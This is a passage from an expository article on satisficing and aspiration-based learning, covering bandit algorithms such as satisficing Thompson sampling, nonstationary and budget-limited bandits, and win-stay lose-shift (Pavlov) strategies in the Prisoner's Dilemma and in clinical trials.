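A neglected arm's share shrinks, so its estimate drifts back toward A even though the learner retains all of its past rewards. If A is above every mean, this drift eventually raises each neglected arm's estimate enough to make the arm attractive again. With A = 1 and shares of 56, 28 and 16 per cent, all three arms have an estimate of 0.888, and none can keep the highest estimate for long.

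### Lowering the aspiration from the evidence

The obvious remedy is to lower A. Shinriki and colleagues tested this on eight-armed bandits whose arms paid 0 or 1, with means drawn at random between 0 and 1. They averaged standard regret over 1,000 runs. With A fixed at 1.0, the regret of RS grew linearly. When RS started with A at 1.0 and adjusted it from the evidence, its regret was much lower, and lower than Sat-UCB+'s.

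Before each choice, the adjusted learner recalculates A as follows:

1. Find the arm with the highest average so far, and call that average m.
2. For each other arm j, with average mⱼ after Nⱼ pulls, compute tⱼ = exp(−Nⱼ·Dⱼ). Here Dⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between 0-or-1 rewards with means mⱼ and m.
3. Compute a candidate aspiration for each of these arms, Aⱼ = m + (m − mⱼ)·tⱼ/(1 − tⱼ).
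4. Use the highest candidate, or the initial A if that is lower.

The quantity tⱼ is the target ratio of arm j's pulls to the leading arm's pulls. It gets smaller as evidence accumulates that arm j is worse. Step 3 solves the share formula for A, which gives the aspiration at which RS would pull the two arms in the target ratio.

Suppose the averages in the example bandit already equal the true means and the worst arm has had 10 pulls. If the middle arm has also had 10 pulls, the rule sets A at 0.908. After 20 pulls of the middle arm, A is 0.828, and after 50 it is 0.801. In general, as Nⱼ grows for every arm, every tⱼ goes to zero and every candidate approaches m from above, while m approaches the best mean. A therefore converges to the best arm's mean, 0.8, rather than to a lower level that would be good enough. Since A always stays slightly above the highest average, the learner is never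 quite satisfied and always has some reason to explore.

The rule can correct an aspiration that is too high, but it never raises A above its initial value, so a learner that starts at 0.5 can still settle on the middle arm.

Shinriki and colleagues' method of adjusting A also lacks a regret guarantee. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi extended their finite-regret argument to aspirations that vary, but only if A stays strictly between the best and second-best means, or eventually settles there. The adjusted A need not do either. No rule could reliably get A into that interval on every bandit within a bounded expected time, because RS would then have constant standard regret everywhere, contradicting Lai and Robbins's theorem. The best possible result is logarithmic growth at the lowest possible rate. If the learner's actual pulls matched the targets, each inferior arm would get about (log n)/D pulls,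 the minimum in that theorem. But Shinriki and colleagues do not prove that the pulls match the targets or claim that the method is optimal in the long run. They tested it only on arms that pay 0 or 1 and never change.

### Rewards that change

Changing rewards can cause problems even when A is always realizable. Suppose a Simple-Sat learner with A = 0.5 has pulled an arm 10,000 times with an average of 0.6, and the arm's mean then drops to 0.3. The average stays at or above 0.5 for about another 5,000 pulls, which add about 1,000 to satisficing regret. Both figures double if the drop comes after 20,000 pulls instead.

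Zhang and colleagues study bandits whose means stay constant within each of L segments and change between them. Every segment has at least one arm whose mean exceeds A, but not necessarily the same one. A learner that knew when the changes would happen could restart a stationary algorithm at each one and have regret of order L. Without that knowledge, the best achievable regret in general is of order L log n for any L of 2 or more, so even a single change at an unknown time rules out a constant bound.

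The logarithm comes from the need to discount old evidence. A learner that judges its arm by recent rewards detects a drop quickly, but it can also mistake an unlucky streak for a drop. Over n rounds it has about n chances to make this mistake, and each false alarm leads it to try arms that may be worse. To keep false alarms rare, it has to wait for a streak so bad that chance would produce it only about once in n rounds. For an arm that has fallen to a distance d below A, this takes on the order of (log n)/d² pulls and adds about (log n)/d to the satisficing regret. In a stationary bandit, the learner can use all its past rewards, and the risk of misjudging a good arm shrinks so fast that the total expected satisficing regret stays finite.

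Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this loss. Their hard case has two arms, one d above A and the other d below it, which swap places at each change. A learner with low regret must switch arms soon after each swap, so its choices reveal roughly when the swap happened. Locating the swap among the many possible times takes information that grows like log n, and the learner can get it only from rewards. Each pull provides information of at most 4d² times the probability that the chosen arm is below A, so the learner must pull the arm below A on the order of (log n)/d² times per change.

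Their own algorithm comes close to this limit. It tries the arms in rotation until a lower confidence bound shows that one is good enough, pulls that arm until an upper confidence bound falls below A, and then returns to the rotation. It calculates both bounds over windows of the most recent rewards, with lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that it can detect a recent decline even when older rewards were high.

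Satisficing is still much easier than optimizing when rewards change. Known methods for tracking the best arm have regret of order √(Ln), up to logarithmic factors. To track the best arm, a learner has to keep testing the others in case one has improved. A satisficing learner can ignore those improvements and only needs to detect a decline in the arm it is pulling, which it can do from the rewards it already observes.

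Simple-Sat can again achieve constant regret if one arm stays above A throughout and no arm ever falls from A or higher to below A. The bound then depends on neither the number of rounds nor the number of changes. Outdated evidence is harmless here because an arm that was good enough remains so. If a failing arm improves, its low average may keep the learner away from it, but the learner can still find the arm that stays above A. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether weaker conditions would also suffice.

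### Limited budgets

A satisfactory arm can also become unavailable because the learner has used up the resource that the arm consumes. In one of the pricing problems that Feng and colleagues simulate in their work on budgets, a seller can charge any whole-number price p from 1 to 10. Each customer buys with probability 1 − p/10, and the seller has stock for 40% of the customers. If the aspiration is an average revenue of 1 per customer, a price of 2 is satisfactory while the stock lasts, since it brings in 1.6. But 80% of customers buy at that price, so the stock runs out about halfway through and the seller earns nothing afterwards. A price of 6 brings in 2.4 per customer, and on average the stock just lasts.

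A resource budget also makes it possible for satisficing regret to exceed standard regret when A is realizable, which cannot happen without a budget. Feng and colleagues give a simple example. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and uses one unit of a resource, another gives no reward and uses nothing, and the learner has n/2 units for n rounds. The highest average reward possible under this budget is 1/2. A learner that alternates between the two arms earns exactly that, so its standard regret is zero. With A = 1/4, however, each of the n/2 rounds on the zero-reward arm adds 1/4 to satisficing regret, for a total of n/8.

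If the learner instead tosses a fair coin each round to choose the arm, every round has an expected reward of 1/2, and satisficing regret is zero as long as the resource lasts. Regret is zero because Feng and colleagues calculate it from the expected reward of the random mixture, not of the arm selected. The learner still earns nothing in about half the rounds, so coin tossing is no better than alternation for a user who needs an adequate reward every round.

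Even the coin-tosser can run out of the resource early. Its consumption matches the budget on average, but chance deviations in the total grow like √n. Over 10,000 rounds, it has no resource left for about the last 40 on average, which adds about 10 to expected satisficing regret. Over a million rounds, the added regret is about 100. So regret is not constant even for a learner that always uses a good-enough mixture whose average consumption fits the budget.

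Feng and colleagues solve this by setting aside a reserve of order √n, up to logarithmic factors, and planning with the rest. The total budget grows in proportion to n, so the reserve becomes a negligible fraction of it in long problems. The algorithm also mixes a little of the empty arm into each candidate to keep spending slightly below the limit. With these precautions, expected satisficing regret is again bounded by a constant when A is attainable within the budget.

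The size of the constant depends on the standard algorithm that supplies the candidates. If that algorithm only guarantees standard regret of order √n, the bound is of order 1/e², where e is how far A falls below the highest average reward the resource limits allow. The bound improves to order 1/e if the algorithm also limits shortfalls in individual rounds, which rules out schedules like the alternating one. In the pricing simulations, with up to 6,000 customers and an aspiration of 1, the new algorithm's satisficing regret levelled off, while that of a Thompson sampling algorithm designed for limited stock kept rising. With an unattainable aspiration of 5, the new algorithm also had lower standard regret than Thompson sampling, because it spent more rounds repeating nearly optimal prices and fewer exploring.

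## Setting the threshold by the cost of learning

So far A has come from outside the problem, like the cloud operator's 99% target, but a designer can instead derive it from the cost of learning. An arm is good enough once searching for a better one would lose more reward than it is likely to gain. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Tse and Van Roy, 2017) proposed an algorithm based on this principle, and *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) worked out the theory.

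### Too many arms, too little time

The simplest case has K arms and no noise. Each arm gives a fixed reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A learner can try at most t arms in t rounds, so its chance of finding the best one is at most t/K. With a million arms and 1,000 rounds, that chance is at most one in a thousand. But finding an arm with a reward of at least 0.9 takes only about ten tries on average.

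Thompson sampling, which pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best, does badly when there are vastly more arms than rounds, because the best arm is almost certainly still untried. It therefore tries a new arm in nearly every round and gets an average reward of 0.5, even if it has already found an arm with a reward of 0.98.

Russo and Van Roy measure losses by discounted regret, which multiplies the loss in round t by αᵗ, for some α below 1, so that early losses count for more. If α is the chance that another round follows, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − α).

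Suppose the learner keeps the first arm that pays at least A = 1 − ε. With an unlimited supply of arms,

discounted regret ≤ 1/(2ε) + ε/(2(1 − α)).

The first term is the loss from searching, since the learner tries about 1/ε arms and loses an extra 1/2 on each. The second is the loss from settling for an arm that is on average ε/2 below the maximum. The sum is smallest at ε = √(1 − α), where it equals 1/√(1 − α).

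| Expected rounds | A | Average number of arms tried | Regret bound when settling at A | Regret of Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

Simon's appendix on the house seller solves the same kind of problem. Setting the acceptance level equal to the value of further search, as Simon did, gives A = 1/(1 + √(1 − α)). For 100 expected rounds this is 0.909, with a regret of 9.09, compared with 9.13 for Russo and Van Roy's 0.9. No other rule does better. In this bandit, satisficing at the right level is therefore optimal once the payoff lost while searching is counted, as Simon conjectured in his Nobel lecture. But the learner, like the house seller, has to know the distribution of payoffs and how long the search can last.

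### Satisficing Thompson sampling

With noisy rewards, one pull no longer reveals whether an arm is good enough. Russo and Van Roy's algorithm, satisficing Thompson sampling, handles this by replacing the best arm with an easier target: the first arm, in some fixed order, whose mean is within ε of the highest possible mean. Writing R* for that highest mean, A = R* − ε. The learner starts with a probability distribution over each arm's mean and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reward. Each round goes as follows:

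1. For every arm tried so far, draw a possible mean at random from the current beliefs about that arm.
2. Go through these arms in the order in which they were first tried, and pull the first one whose drawn mean is at least A.
3. If no drawn mean reaches A, pull a new arm.

Because of the random draws, the learner pulls each tried arm with exactly the probability that it is the target, and tries a new arm with the probability that none of the tried arms is good enough. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, all means between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and A = 0.9. An untried arm has a 10% chance of being good enough. If the first arm returns 0 on its first pull, its chance drops to 1%, and the learner almost certainly moves on. If it returns 1, the chance rises to 19%, and after ten 1s in a row it is 69%.

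Setting ε to zero gives ordinary Thompson sampling. With finitely many arms, the learner does not know the highest mean in advance, so it draws a possible mean for each arm and sets the threshold ε below the highest draw. In the example bandit with ε = 0.25, the best and middle arms are both within the tolerance, and the target is whichever comes first in the order.

Russo and Van Roy simulated 250 arms with ε = 0.05, averaging over 5,000 random problems. Regret per round fell much faster in the early rounds with satisficing Thompson sampling than with the ordinary version, with or without noise. They also simulated a problem modelled on online advertising, where each of 400 advertisements had its own effect on revenue and shared two features with others. Over 50 rounds, satisficing Thompson sampling earned 1.21 per round and Thompson sampling 0.67. A satisficing learner that ignored the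 shared features earned 0.79, so most of the advantage came from combining a tolerance with learning about some advertisements from the results of others.

### How rare good arms are

Russo and Van Roy's satisficing regret is the discounted sum of R* − ε − reward. Unlike the measure that Michel and colleagues use, it gives credit for rewards above A, so it can be negative. Adding ε/(1 − α) turns it back into discounted regret relative to the best arm. Their general bound is

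discounted satisficing regret ≤ √(Γ · I / (1 − α²)).

Here I is the mutual information between the target and the arms' true means, which measures how much the learner must find out to identify the target. The information ratio Γ is the squared expected loss per unit of information gained, averaged over time.

Finding the best of K equally promising arms takes log K units of information, which grows without limit as arms are added. The information needed to find the satisficing target stays bounded. If p is the probability that a new arm is within ε of the best, the target is on average 1/p places down the list, and I is at most 1 + log(1/p). Since the learner has to try about 1/p arms, Γ is of order 1/p. The satisficing regret is therefore at most √(1/(p(1 − α))), up to logarithmic factors.

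A tolerance saves a lot of learning only if it admits a reasonable share of the arms. If the arms' means are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p equals ε. For ε = 0.1 and 10,000 expected rounds, the full formula gives about 1,890. Adding 0.1 × 10,000 for the tolerance brings the total to 2,890, compared with 5,000 for Thompson sampling. If only one arm in a thousand were within 0.1 of the best, the formula would give about 29,000, which is useless because no learner can lose more than 10,000. Russo and Van Roy also prove that the dependence on p is unavoidable in general, using a set of arms in which a fraction p are only slightly better than the rest.

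### Choosing the target by its price in bits

"The first arm within ε" is only one possible target, and another might require less information for the same loss of reward. Russo and Van Roy connect the choice of target to rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that studies how far a message can be compressed at a given loss of accuracy. In one of their examples, an outpost has full sensor readings and transcripts of intercepted messages, and a command centre must issue orders. The rate-distortion function is the least information the outpost must send, on average, to keep the loss in the quality of the orders below a chosen limit. In a bandit, the arms' true means correspond to the outpost's observations, and the choice of arm to the orders.

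Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the learner calculate its own target. In every round, it looks for the target that minimizes

information needed to identify the target + β × expected squared shortfall from the best arm.

The designer chooses β, which sets how much information a given reduction in the squared shortfall is worth. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. One arm yields 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, another yields 0.3 and 0.8, and a steady arm yields 0.6 in both. Finding the best arm takes one bit of information, to tell the situations apart. Choosing the steady arm takes none, but it yields 0.2 less than the best arm, a squared shortfall of 0.04. The steady arm is therefore the better of these two targets when 0.04β < 1, or β < 25. With β = 20, the learner pulls the steady arm forever and never learns which arm is best, because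 the steady arm yields the same in both situations.

In larger problems the learner approximates the best target with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method from information theory:

1. Draw a set of possible environments from current beliefs, and give every arm the same probability in each.
2. Average each arm's probability over the environments to get its overall popularity.
3. In each environment, reset every arm's probability in proportion to its popularity times exp(−β × its squared shortfall there).
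4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities settle. Then pick one of the environments at random and draw an arm using the probabilities for that environment.

Weighting by popularity favours arms that do well in many environments, because the learner can choose them without knowing which environment it is in. At β = 0, the choice does not depend on rewards, and as β grows, the method approaches Thompson sampling.

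In experiments with up to 250 arms, intermediate values of β led the learner to a good arm sooner than it could have found the best one. Some values also led it to the best arm faster than Thompson sampling did. Arumugam and Van Roy explain that when the tolerated shortfall is smaller than the gap between the two best arms, the easier target still leads to the best arm.

Later work kept the calculated target but changed how the learner pursues it. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) replaced Thompson sampling with a rule that weighs expected regret against the information each pull provides about the target. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) extended satisficing targets to neural-network agents whose actions have delayed consequences.

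### A target that follows the optimum

A threshold derived in this way depends on the horizon. In the noiseless bandit, Russo and Van Roy's learner raises A from 0.9 to 0.999 when the horizon grows from 100 rounds to a million, while a learner with an outside threshold of 0.5 still keeps the first arm that pays at least 0.5. Russo and Van Roy also simulated noisy arms with evenly spread means, over horizons from about 150 to 36,000 rounds. They used a tolerance of 3/√T, where T is the number of rounds, which puts A at about 0.75 for the shortest horizon and 0.98 for the longest. Total regret appeared to grow like √T, so the average loss per round shrank toward zero. Their general bound guarantees only that regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3), which still implies a vanishing average loss.

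Arumugam and Van Roy's theory has the same implication. Their regret bound sets β = T/Γ, so a longer horizon or information that is easier to acquire (a lower Γ) puts more weight on the shortfall. With Γ = 2, the steady arm is the better target for horizons below 50 rounds, and the best arm is better beyond that. They also tested a learner that recalculates β from an estimate of the current Γ. As its uncertainty falls, β rises and the target moves toward the best arm. With 50 arms and rewards of 0 or 1, this learner found the best arm much faster than learners with a fixed β. With normally distributed rewards, the improvement was slight.

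Such a learner therefore remains a satisficer as long as its tolerance is fixed. It can stay on an inferior arm forever, and Russo and Van Roy accept that its regret per round does not converge to zero. But A is not tied to any particular payoff. If the best available payoff rises, or learning becomes easier, the same designer will set a higher A. If learning took no effort, A would equal the best mean. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) apply learning targets to reinforcement learning in general, and argue that minimizing regret "retains the spirit of maximization" because the optimum is unknown. The designer here satisfices because learning takes effort, whereas the cloud operator would have no use for a higher standard even if learning took none.

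The threshold can also fall over time. With a constant α, the expected number of remaining rounds never changes, so A stays the same. With a known deadline, a better arm is worth less as the deadline approaches, so the optimal A declines, like the house seller's acceptance price. The approaching deadline causes this decline, whereas an adaptive aspiration falls in response to disappointing payoffs.

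The approach saves data but not calculation, which Simon also wanted satisficing to reduce. In the experiments, Arumugam and Van Roy's learner drew 64 possible environments every round and ran up to 100 iterations of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on them, which is more work than ordinary Thompson sampling requires. The learner also depends on its initial beliefs. If those beliefs allow arms to have means up to 1 when no arm's mean exceeds 0.8, a tolerance of 0.1 sets A at 0.9, which no arm can meet. The learner then keeps abandoning arms and trying new ones, much as Thompson sampling does.

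### When there is no best arm

A tolerance relative to the best arm makes no sense if rewards have no upper limit. *Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (2025) avoids the problem by ranking arms instead, so a learner can look for an arm in, say, the top 1%. The target then depends on how common good arms are.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, let the target grow throughout learning. They define the "bit-equivalent" of a reward level as the least information about the environment needed to choose an action with that expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some learner can keep reaching reward levels whose bit-equivalent grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An unlimited supply of arms is not enough if the arms' means are independent draws from the same distribution, because a learner has tried at most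 T arms after T rounds, and picking one of them takes at most log T units of information.

Their open-ended example has an endless list of components, and an action is any finite selection from the list. The expected reward is the sum of the selected components' values, which come from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. About 16% of the values are positive. A learner that knows the first m values can select the positive ones and leave out the rest, which gives an expected reward of about 0.083m, so it can always gain more by learning about further components.

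Ordinary Thompson sampling fails here because it draws positive values for about 16% of the untested components and includes all of those, although each loses 1 on average. A learner restricted to a fixed number of components avoids these losses but eventually stops improving. Zhu and Van Roy's algorithm applies Thompson sampling to the first m components and raises m over time. They prove that a suitable schedule for m makes the bit-equivalent grow at the fastest possible rate, but note that the method may be fragile in practice because the designer has to supply that schedule.

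## Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift is the simplest aspiration rule. The learner remembers only its last action and payoff. It repeats the action if the payoff was at least the aspiration level A and switches otherwise. The rule never settles on the best arm of a noisy bandit, but two players who both follow it can sustain mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Robbins's two coins

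Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, analysed the rule for a gambler with two coins of unknown bias. The gambler tosses one coin per round and wins a dollar for heads. After heads the gambler keeps the same coin, and after tails changes to the other. If m is the average of the two coins' chances of heads and h is half the difference between them, then

long-run winnings per toss = m + h²/(1 − m).

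For coins that land heads with probability 0.8 and 0.6, this gives 0.733. Choosing a coin at random for each toss would give 0.7. Robbins also found the worst case, in which one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads 58.6% of the time. The gambler then averages 17.2 cents less per toss than they would by always using the better coin. Someone who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can average 50 cents less.

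With more than two arms, suppose the learner responds to a failure by choosing at random among the other arms. If xᵢ is the long-run share of rounds spent on arm i, the learner leaves that arm in a fraction xᵢ(1 − μᵢ) of all rounds. Arrivals and departures balance at every arm only when this fraction is the same for all of them, so

long-run share of arm i is proportional to 1/(1 − μᵢ).

In the example bandit, the arms' shares are 56%, 28% and 16%, the same as for Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS) with A = 1. The average reward is about 0.66, compared with 0.57 for random choice and 0.8 for the best arm. The learner fails in about a third of rounds and changes arms after each failure, so it never settles on one.

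At A = 1, an arm's RS value is minus the number of times it has returned 0, so an RS learner also stays with an arm while it keeps returning 1.

When rewards are 0 or 1, every A above 0 and no higher than 1 produces the same behaviour. A learner that needs only 0.5 on average therefore cannot settle on the middle arm, because a single 0 makes it switch. It also keeps returning to the worst arm, which adds about 0.03 per round to its satisficing regret at A = 0.5. With other kinds of reward, an arm's share of rounds is inversely proportional to its chance of giving less than A. If that chance is zero, the learner never leaves the arm once it finds it. At A = 0.5, for example, the learner would stay on an arm that always gives 0.6, even if another arm gave 1 nine times out of ten.

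In *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit* (1972), Berry proved that staying after a success is part of optimal play when there are two independent arms with 0-or-1 rewards. Win-stay, lose-shift loses reward because it also leaves an arm after every failure, however good the arm's record. Robbins described a different rule whose average reward does approach that of the better arm. The gambler tries each arm at fixed, increasingly rare times, whatever the results, and otherwise uses the arm with the higher average so far. But this requires remembering all past results.

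### Play-the-winner trials

In 1969 Marvin Zelen proposed the two-coin rule for clinical trials under the name "play-the-winner". After a success the next patient gets the same treatment, and after a failure the next patient gets the other one. *Play-the-Winner Rule and Adaptive Designs of Clinical Trials* (Wang and Pullman, 2001) argues that such designs are ethically preferable in desperate medical situations. If the treatments succeed with probability 0.8 and 0.6, two thirds of the patients in a long trial get the better one, compared with half under ordinary randomization.

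Patients treated after the trial depend on its conclusion being right, so their outcomes matter too. Wang and Pullman prove that play-the-winner produces more successes overall than randomization if enough of the patients are in the trial. For these success rates and 100 patients, about 97 must take part to meet their condition. The condition is conservative because the proof allows for the worst possible outcome among the remaining patients.

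Surgeons used the design to test drugs against blood clots in digestive surgery. But a doctor who knows the last result also knows the next treatment, and may choose whom to enrol accordingly. L. J. Wei and S. Durham's 1978 randomized version makes the next treatment uncertain while still favouring the more successful one. A 1985 trial of extracorporeal circulation for newborns with respiratory failure used this version. Wang and Pullman note that adaptive designs had nevertheless remained outside mainstream practice.

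### The position of A in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the example dilemma, the two actions fully determine the payoffs, so a player's behaviour depends on where A lies among S = 0, P = 1, R = 3 and T = 4. The table shows how two players with the same A behave after a round in which only one of them defected.

| A | Payoffs that disappoint | What the two players do next | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
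| 0 or less | None | Repeat the same actions forever | 4 and 0 |
| Above 0, up to 1 | 0 | Both defect forever | 1 each |
| Above 1, up to 3 | 0 and 1 | Both defect once, then both cooperate | 3 each |
| Above 3, up to 4 | 0, 1 and 3 | Alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation | 2 each |
| Above 4 | All | Take turns exploiting each other | 2 each |

With A between S and P, a player who has defected never returns to cooperation, because defecting always yields at least 1. This is GRIM, except that the player also defects forever after defecting by mistake. With A between R and T, even mutual cooperation leaves both players dissatisfied, because only a payoff of 4 would satisfy them. They both defect, get 1, return to cooperation and become dissatisfied again. Raising A from 2 to 3.5 therefore lowers their average payoff from 3 to 2.

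When A lies between P and R, the rule is the strategy game theorists call Pavlov. David and Vivian Kraines studied it under that name in the late 1980s. Brembs (1996) remarks in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* that "Skinner" would have been a better name, since the strategy resembles operant rather than classical conditioning. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* places Pavlov in a family that also includes rules with A in other positions and rules that average payoffs over several rounds.

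### How Pavlov responds to mistakes and to defectors

A player gets 3 or 4 only when the other player has cooperated. Pavlov therefore repeats its action after the other's cooperation and changes it after the other's defection, although it needs to know only its own action and payoff. An equivalent description is that it cooperates if both players chose the same action in the previous round. Two Pavlov players recover from a mistake as follows:

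1. Both are cooperating when one defects by mistake. The defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.
2. The defector is satisfied and defects again. The other is disappointed and changes to defection, so both get 1.
3. Both are disappointed and change to cooperation, and both get 3 again.

The mistake lowers the pair's combined payoff by 6 points. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, calculate the average payoff when each player takes the wrong action with a small probability ε. In the example dilemma, this average is about 3 − 6ε, or 2.94 if mistakes occur 1% of the time.

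Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's two computer tournaments around 1980, recovers from mistakes much less well. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Their long-run average payoff is (R + S + T + P)/4, or 2 here, however rare mistakes are. No aspiration level produces tit-for-tat, because it abandons defection after a payoff of 4 but continues it after a payoff of 1.

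Pavlov does badly against an unconditional defector. It cooperates and gets 0, then switches to defection and gets 1, which is also below its aspiration level, so it switches back to cooperation. It averages 0.5 per round, while the defector averages 2.5. Pavlov would have earned 1 per round by always defecting.

The formula for bandits explains this failure. Against a machine that cooperates with a fixed probability q below 1, Pavlov's payoff falls below A with probability 1 − q whichever action it takes, so it uses each action half the time. Defecting always brings an extra 1, but this doesn't affect Pavlov's choices because they depend only on whether a payoff reached A. Pavlov therefore earns 0.5 less per round than constant defection would.

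The same insensitivity benefits Pavlov against an unconditional cooperator. If Pavlov defects once by mistake, it gets 4 and keeps defecting until the next mistake. When mistakes are rare, it spends half the time cooperating and half defecting, so it averages 3.5 while the cooperator averages 1.5.

Anyone facing a Pavlov player has only a few ways to play in the long run. Constant cooperation yields R per round. Constant defection meets cooperation and defection in turn, and yields (T + P)/2. Cooperating whenever Pavlov defects keeps it defecting and yields only S. Constant cooperation is therefore the best of these if

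2R > T + P.

This holds in the example dilemma, since 6 is greater than 5. So a Pavlov player who cooperates with another is playing a best reply in the repeated game, although defection would yield a higher payoff in any single round. Neither player calculates this, and they reach the best joint outcome because A lies between P and R.

### Evolutionary simulations

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made the rule prominent with *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). Each strategy in their model consisted of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each payoff the player might have received in the previous round. The model did not include aspirations. Pavlov cooperates after R and P and defects after S and T, so its probabilities, in the order R, S, T, P, are 1, 0, 0 and 1.

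Brembs describes 40 runs, each starting with a population that cooperated half the time regardless of what had happened before. Strategies with higher payoffs grew more common from one generation to the next. About once every 100 generations, a few players with a new, randomly chosen strategy entered the population, for a total of about 100,000 new strategies per run. In more than 80% of the runs, a strategy close to Pavlov eventually took over.

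In one simulation run that Brembs shows, defectors dominated for about 92,000 generations before a strategy like tit-for-tat replaced them. More forgiving strategies followed, which allowed defectors to return. Tit-for-tat then returned and gave way to a strategy that cooperated with probability 0.999 after R, 0.001 after S, 0.007 after T and 0.946 after P. That strategy still dominated after ten million generations.

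Pavlov cannot spread among defectors, because they exploit it every second round. Sigmund (1998) explains in *The Social Life of Automata* that a stricter strategy, such as tit-for-tat or GRIM, has to displace them first. Pavlov can then take over because it handles mistakes better. It also exploits unconditional cooperators, which keeps them rare. In a cooperative population without mistakes, unconditional cooperators do as well as tit-for-tat, so their numbers can drift upward until defectors have enough victims to return.

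Pavlov did not always succeed, even in Nowak and Sigmund's own work. Brembs reports that another of their models allowed only the sixteen strategies that respond to the last round in a fixed way, apart from small errors. For some mutation rates, the population never settled. Pavlov and a generous form of tit-for-tat replaced tit-for-tat, then lost ground to a strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection, which is win-stay, lose-shift with A between R and T. Unconditional defectors and GRIM players displaced that strategy, and tit-for-tat displaced them. When errors were frequent, the cycles disappeared and defection prevailed.

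### Payoffs that favour Pavlov

The condition 2R > T + P also determines whether a few defectors can invade a Pavlov population. Defectors average (T + P)/2 against Pavlov players, who get R from one another. In the commonly used dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two sides of the condition are equal. Brembs notes that a slightly less forgiving version of Pavlov, which cooperates after mutual defection with probability 0.995, can resist defectors with these payoffs.

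Many later models use a simpler dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. The condition then becomes b > 2c. The example dilemma is of this kind, with b = 3, c = 1 and one point added to every payoff.

Imhof and colleagues studied the contest in large but finite populations. At each step one player reproduces, with a probability that rises with its payoff, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen player. Offspring occasionally adopt a different strategy. When the only strategies are Pavlov and unconditional defection, and payoffs have a weak effect on reproduction, Pavlov prevails if b > 3c. When b = 3c, the two strategies earn the same in a population divided equally between them. This is the case in the example dilemma, where each strategy averages 1.75.

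Adding tit-for-tat lowers the threshold to b > 2c. Tit-for-tat never prevails itself, but it displaces the defectors, and Pavlov then displaces it. For a population of 10,000 with c = 1, Imhof and colleagues calculated that defectors dominate 92% of the time at b = 2, while Pavlov dominates 96.5% of the time at b = 2.5. When they also added a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten, it dominated 67% of the time at b = 2, but Pavlov still dominated 94% of the time at b = 2.5. Pavlov thus needs cooperation to be fairly productive, and more lenient versions of tit-for-tat can do better when it is not.

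### Timing, observation and imitation

Pavlov's recovery from mistakes also depends on both players moving at the same time. Suppose they take turns instead, and each responds to the latest action of both. If one defects by mistake, the other defects in reply. The first then returns to cooperation, but the second keeps defecting because it is now exploiting a cooperator. Each player then cooperates in only one of every three of its turns, and the two never cooperate together until another mistake happens. Sigmund (1998), in *Complex Adaptive Systems and the Evolution of Reciprocation*, reports that simulations with alternating moves favour a different strategy, Firm But Fair, which defects only after an unwarranted defection by the other player.

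With simultaneous moves, Pavlov can also recover when a player misreads the other's move. This gives it an advantage over contrite tit-for-tat, which accepts punishment after its own mistaken defections. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) shows that contrite tit-for-tat does better than Pavlov among defectors and handles mistaken actions well. But if one of two contrite players wrongly believes that the other has defected without cause, they keep punishing each other.

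In most evolutionary models, successful strategies spread by exact copying. Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead consider players who see only one another's moves over a limited number of rounds and must infer the prevailing strategy before choosing a reply. Such a population can move from universal defection to cooperation based on win-stay, lose-shift if cooperating reduces a player's own payoff only slightly and the observations leave enough uncertainty about the strategy in use.

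In *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2012) had dissatisfied players try to imitate a neighbour instead of simply switching actions. Players occupy a square grid, play against their four neighbours, and keep their action if their total payoff reaches the aspiration level A. When the grid starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, an A low enough to satisfy everyone leaves the initial mixture unchanged. A very high A leaves everyone dissatisfied, and imitation then spreads defection. At intermediate levels, almost everyone may end up cooperating, because clustered cooperators are satisfied while the defectors beside them are not. For some values of A, a single block of four cooperators can take over a grid of defectors.

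## Bush–Mosteller learning with a fixed aspiration

With an aspiration of A = 2, a win-stay, lose-shift player always switches actions after a payoff of 1.9 and never after a payoff of 2.1. A Bush–Mosteller learner instead chooses at random, with a probability for each action that depends on past payoffs. A payoff above A raises the probability of the action just taken, and a payoff below A lowers it, with larger changes for payoffs further from A. If A is fixed between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, two such learners are certain to end up cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but unless they learn fast, this can take too long to observe.

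### From the law of effect to the Prisoner's Dilemma

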